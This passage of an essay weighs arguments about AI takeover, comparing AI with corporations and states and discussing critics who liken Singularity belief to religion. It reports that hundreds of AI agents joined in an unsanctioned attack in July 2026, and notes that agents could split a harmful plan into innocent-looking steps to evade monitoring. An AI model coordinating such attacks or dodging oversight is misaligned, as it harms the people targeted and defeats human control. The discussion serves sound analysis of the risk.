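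The argument for a takeover depends on a machine having plans that its opponents can't foresee. But outsiders can usually work out a corporation's plans, because its strategists think much as they do. Outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one the corporation has chosen.

Arbital also says that companies show little interest in improving how they think. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a LessWrong post, argues instead that many organizations already exceed human intelligence and actively work to become more intelligent, for example by hiring analysts and buying decision-making software. If so, the premises of the intelligence explosion have been true for a long time, and no explosion has followed. The observation is useful, but a company, like Engelbart's laboratory, can improve its tools and organization without improving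 the brains of its staff, which until recently did nearly all of its thinking. The gains from better organization are therefore weak evidence about the gains from a better mind.

The reply implies that if governments struggle to control corporations, which are slow, depend on people and are no smarter than their best employees, they should expect more trouble with machines that have none of these weaknesses. Chiang and Maly mostly place the danger in today's economy rather than in a future machine. Their comparison would be a reason to worry less about AI only if something that restrains corporations would also restrain AI. Kuipers believes the risk from robots is small, but his comparison of robots to corporations doesn't show that.

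### Danger without a single ruler

Corporations are powerful agents with narrow goals, and they have existed for centuries without any of them taking over the world, in large part because they have rivals. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay in the online magazine Edge, predicts that machines will likewise compete for resources and survival. It calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but also a great force for good, because competition made them provide useful products. On this view, the fourth step of the argument fails because no system gets far enough ahead to take control, and the result resembles a market.

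However, competition among the strong doesn't always protect the weak. The European powers were rivals in the 1880s, yet they met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. Companies compete to serve people because people have money and labor to offer. If machines could do all the work and owned most of the property, they would have less reason to compete for human customers.

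A talk on Edge extends the comparison to nation states. The speaker describes states and corporations as intelligences that are much more powerful than people in some ways and much weaker in others, and that develop goals neither their founders nor their members chose. Such a system can have a hostile goal without anyone designing it or any central mind holding it.

In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that hundreds of AI agents had acted together the month before in an attack that nobody had sanctioned. No singleton existed at the time, so AI systems can evidently cause serious trouble together without ruling the world or even being one system.

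The attack is weaker evidence about the fifth step, because joining an attack is much easier than governing, and a large group of agents might disagree about what to do next, as human alliances often do. But the incident undermines the hope that many separate systems will keep one another in check. Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to have many members if they can act as a single decision-making agency. Copies of one model might manage this more easily than rival companies or countries, because they would start with the same habits and could predict one another well. Preventing such coordination would require monitoring the messages between agents as well as each agent's behavior, since a group can divide a harmful plan into steps that look innocent on their own.

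## The charge that the Singularity is a religious belief

The argument for a machine takeover concludes that a being far greater than humans will bring either paradise or the end of humanity. To many critics this sounds like religion. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, called belief in the Singularity "basically a modern version of a religious belief system". In his 2011 essay, Szabo called the Singularity "basically a religious idea" and took the capital letter as a sign of this.

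Calling the Singularity a religious belief can mean that the belief resembles a religion, that people hold it for religious or political reasons, or that it is false. Critics often argue for either of the first two claims and leave readers to conclude that the belief is false, but each claim needs its own evidence.

### The Rapture and the Singularity

In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, compared Kurzweil's forecast with popular American Christianity. The closest match was with the beliefs of Hal Lindsey, co-author of the 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth*. Lindsey expected Jesus to lift believers into the air, an event known as the rapture. Seven years of turmoil and a thousand years of peace would follow, and then Jesus would take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and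 earth.

Kurzweil also describes the future in stages. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs and puts the Singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through space and rearranges matter to compute as well as possible, until the whole universe is intelligent. Lindsey promises believers new bodies that never age, and Kurzweil writes that "our mortality will be in our own hands". Both expected the changes they described to begin within about a generation.

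Cole-Turner also sees profound differences between the two views. The most obvious is the cause of the change, which Lindsey attributes to God and Kurzweil to engineers. Lindsey found his timetable in the Bible, while Kurzweil relies on measurable trends in computing, even if he extends them too far.

Some of the similarities are only in the wording. Cole-Turner notes that the pastor Rick Warren tells his readers they are "a work in progress", and that Bostrom uses nearly the same words about human nature. But Warren means that people should become more like Jesus in character, and he describes the idea that they could become gods as Satan's oldest temptation.

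Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, matched futurists' hopes to the attributes of God in his blog post *A Superlative Schema* (2007). Omniscience becomes superintelligence, omnipotence becomes "supercapacitation" (often a hugely extended life), and perfect goodness becomes "superabundance". Carrico thought the divine attributes were incoherent, since a god who can do anything seems unable to know everything in advance. He argued that the technological versions get their emotional appeal from the religious ones, but that any real content they have comes from ordinary science, health care and public investment.

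Carrico accepted that no technology could provide literally unlimited powers, and this weakens the comparison. A machine could be far better than people at AI research and still be nowhere near omniscient, just as Deep Blue was when it beat Kasparov. A reader responded to the post by quoting the science fiction writer Damien Broderick, who had told fellow futurists that a conscious being that cannot die is impossible, because anything made of parts can break. Futurists who accept that are hoping for a very long life, which is more modest than hoping for an eternal one.

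The scheme fits Kurzweil's hopes much better than Yudkowsky's fears. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence will by default have enormous power but lack the goodness that believers attribute to God, because it will have no particular concern for people.

### Punishment and salvation

One idea posted on LessWrong does look like a religious fear. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence working for the good of humanity might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. The threat would give people a reason to help build it sooner, and the sooner it existed, the more lives it could save. The idea became known as Roko's Basilisk. Some readers found it very distressing, and Yudkowsky deleted the post.

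*Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, an article in *Implicit Religion*, connects the episode to older religious arguments. It presents the expectation of a Singularity that acts like a person as "implicit religion", or religion in a setting people regard as secular. It also points to a tension in the community, which treated religion as the opposite of rationality and then returned to religious stories.

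The "Pascal" in the title is Blaise Pascal, who argued in the 17th century that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A standard objection is that a different god might punish the same belief. The resemblance to religion is useful here because this objection, which philosophers have had centuries to examine, also works against Roko's argument. One can just as easily imagine a superintelligence that punishes people who did help to build it, perhaps for being reckless. If there is no reason to think one machine more likely than the other, the threats give no guidance.

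The article criticizes a fear that exists in Yudkowsky's community but isn't his main one. He usually describes a machine that kills people, whether or not they believed in it, because they are in its way or because it can use their atoms.

Lanier's complaint was partly about salvation. He said believers get an afterlife from the Singularity because they will be "on the inside track" when it happens. This misdescribes Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a friendly AI helps everyone, including skeptics, and an unfriendly one kills everyone, including its builders' donors. A LessWrong commenter noted that people can benefit from others' efforts to prevent an AI disaster without contributing, as they can with an asteroid, whereas religions often make salvation depend on a person's own faith or conduct.

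Another commenter had met just one person at a gathering of the community who thought that only those who contributed to the technology would deserve its benefits. Lanier's remark is more plausible about a future without a singleton, in which the owners of AI companies might become immensely rich. But that advantage depends on owning shares, which investors can do without believing in the Singularity.

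Some Singularity enthusiasts have also had rituals and communities, as religions do. *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, a LessWrong discussion that began with links for and against the comparison, mentions a Facebook group called Singularity 2045. The group planned to send messages about the Singularity to friends or strangers on the first day of every month by 8:45 p.m., chosen because it is 20:45 on a 24-hour clock. It also said that greater awareness would make the Singularity happen sooner.

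The person who started the discussion didn't think it was worth arguing over the boundaries of a term as vague as "religion", and wanted people to ask whether the Singularity is plausible and what its consequences would be. A commenter joked that if it is a religion, "it is the only religion with a plausible mechanism of action". Thorstad and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the mechanism is plausible, but they can argue about the returns to intelligence without mentioning religion.

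### Why people believe it

Carrico thought the hopes he criticized came from a deep fear of human limits. A reader of his post quoted the philosopher and psychologist William James, who wrote that people need "a life not correlated with death". Such a fear plausibly explains part of Kurzweil's enthusiasm. He has kept his late father's papers in the hope that an AI could one day use them to recreate him.

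The fear of death is a much weaker explanation for the belief that machines will probably kill everybody. Venkatesh Rao, whose blog Ribbonfarm published Travers's guest posts, offered a different one in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), a series of tweets aimed mainly at fears like Yudkowsky's. Rao observed that the people most worried about superintelligence also tend to think they are the smartest people around. They have done well in a civilization that rewards cleverness, so they assume cleverness will always decide who wins, and they imagine a rival with more of it. "Top dogs always fight imaginary gods," he wrote. Rao, who was good at drawing two-by-two diagrams, joked that his equivalent would be to worry about someone discovering a diagram that could destroy the world.

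This may well be true of some people, but it is hard to test. Someone could just as easily say that critics underestimate intelligence because they have succeeded through charm or family connections, or that comfortable people deny the danger because they don't want their lives to change.

Rao also gave reasons that don't depend on anyone's motives. He pointed to the disappointing lives of many people with record-breaking IQs as evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. This evidence is relevant, but it only compares humans with one another, and they differ much less from each other than from chimpanzees.

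Rao compared the hope that improvements in AI will add up to general intelligence with a belief that better and better airplanes will eventually become a time machine. That analogy now looks as wrong as Szabo's forecast that specialized software would beat general machines. Rao also said that "there is no AI alignment problem", meaning no special difficulty in getting AI systems to do what people intend. The AI agents' attack in July 2026 is a clear counterexample to that claim.

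Rao's favorite comparison for the talk of superintelligence was alchemy, which inspired real discoveries in chemistry although the alchemists were after gold and eternal life. He was glad that the talk had led a few talented people to build interesting systems at OpenAI and DeepMind. His comparison makes it harder to dismiss a belief because of its motives, since those systems work regardless of why people wanted to build them.

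### The political version

Carrico's main objection was political. In *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008), he argued that people who dream of superhuman powers tend to disdain the actual struggles over who controls and benefits from technology. In his view, they replace an open future with a particular outcome they call "the future", and their belief works as an ideology even if it involves no worship.

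A reader of *A Superlative Schema* replied that decisions today often depend on forecasts. For example, if medicine might soon allow today's five-year-olds, but not today's fifty-year-olds, to live a thousand years, that is a reason to put more effort into preventing deaths among the children. The reader also objected to stretching Carrico's term "Robot Cultist" to cover anyone who thinks that powerful AI is likely this century and extremely important. Carrico answered that he had nothing against foresight, but wanted forecasts to start from present problems and reflect the many different people with a stake in them. This is sensible advice about forecasting, but it isn't evidence about how likely an intelligence explosion is.

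The philosopher Émile Torres has made a similar charge more recently. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley. These beliefs include Singularitarianism and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to greatly extend human abilities. Torres calls the group "a new, secular religion" in which people build heaven themselves, and worries that believers in a coming paradise could justify almost anything to reach it. The charge covers both hopes like Kurzweil's and fears like Yudkowsky's.

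In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan replied that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so. Brennan also objected to treating these beliefs as a single ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths that AI could have prevented.

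The sharpest disagreement is over what the beliefs might lead people to do. Torres criticized Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Brennan answered that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, which would be hard to enforce without some threat of force. Torres still has a point, because a person who is certain that everyone will otherwise die can justify much more than someone who thinks it merely possible. But this is a reason for believers to be careful about how sure they are and what they do, even if they are right about AI.

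Brennan concluded that the real disagreement is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause human extinction within thirty years. That is mostly right, although Brennan also grants that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, because they mostly talk to one another.

### What motives can show

Bad motives make a person's word weaker evidence for a belief, but they don't make the belief false. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance and then hears that an AI researcher expects one. If researchers are four times as likely to expect an explosion when one is coming as when one isn't, the chance rises to 50%. If this researcher turns out to be someone who would have expected an explosion whether or not one was coming, out of a wish to live forever, the testimony is no evidence either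 way, and the chance returns to 20% but doesn't fall below it.

Agreement between believers needs the same caution. Under the same assumptions, if two researchers formed their opinions independently, their agreement would raise the chance to 80%, but if one learned the opinion from the other, the chance should stay at 50%. Many people who fear superintelligence have read the same few writers and belong to the same circles, so their number is weaker evidence than it looks.

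This discount applies to believers' intuitions about how likely the Singularity is or when it will come, but not to arguments or measurements that other people can check. Someone who distrusts Yudkowsky completely can still examine whether AI companies make faster progress as machines take over more of their research.

In the 2012 book chapter "Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic", Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues argued that believers have neither a sound proof nor good evidence and so rely on faith. They did not conclude that the Singularity won't happen. Their criticism is more useful than a list of the belief's religious features because believers can answer it with evidence.

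Not everyone regards "religious" as an insult. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, wrote in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) that the Singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views. A critic of transhumanism writing for The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, found it odd to condemn a movement just for being like a religion, and recalled that people had made the same charge against environmentalism. Some environmentalists may treat nature as sacred, but that doesn't affect whether claims about ocean temperatures are true.

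The history of religion suggests a way to test how believers in the Singularity treat evidence. Lindsey thought the events he predicted could all take place within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. Cole-Turner observes that when a prediction with a date fails, people often revise the date and keep the broader faith. Kurzweil's date for human-level machines and Vinge's latest likely date for the Singularity both fall by the end of 2030. If those dates pass without the predicted events, believers who explain which premise was wrong will be treating the Singularity as an ordinary forecast, rather than simply choosing later dates as Lindsey's readers did after 1988.
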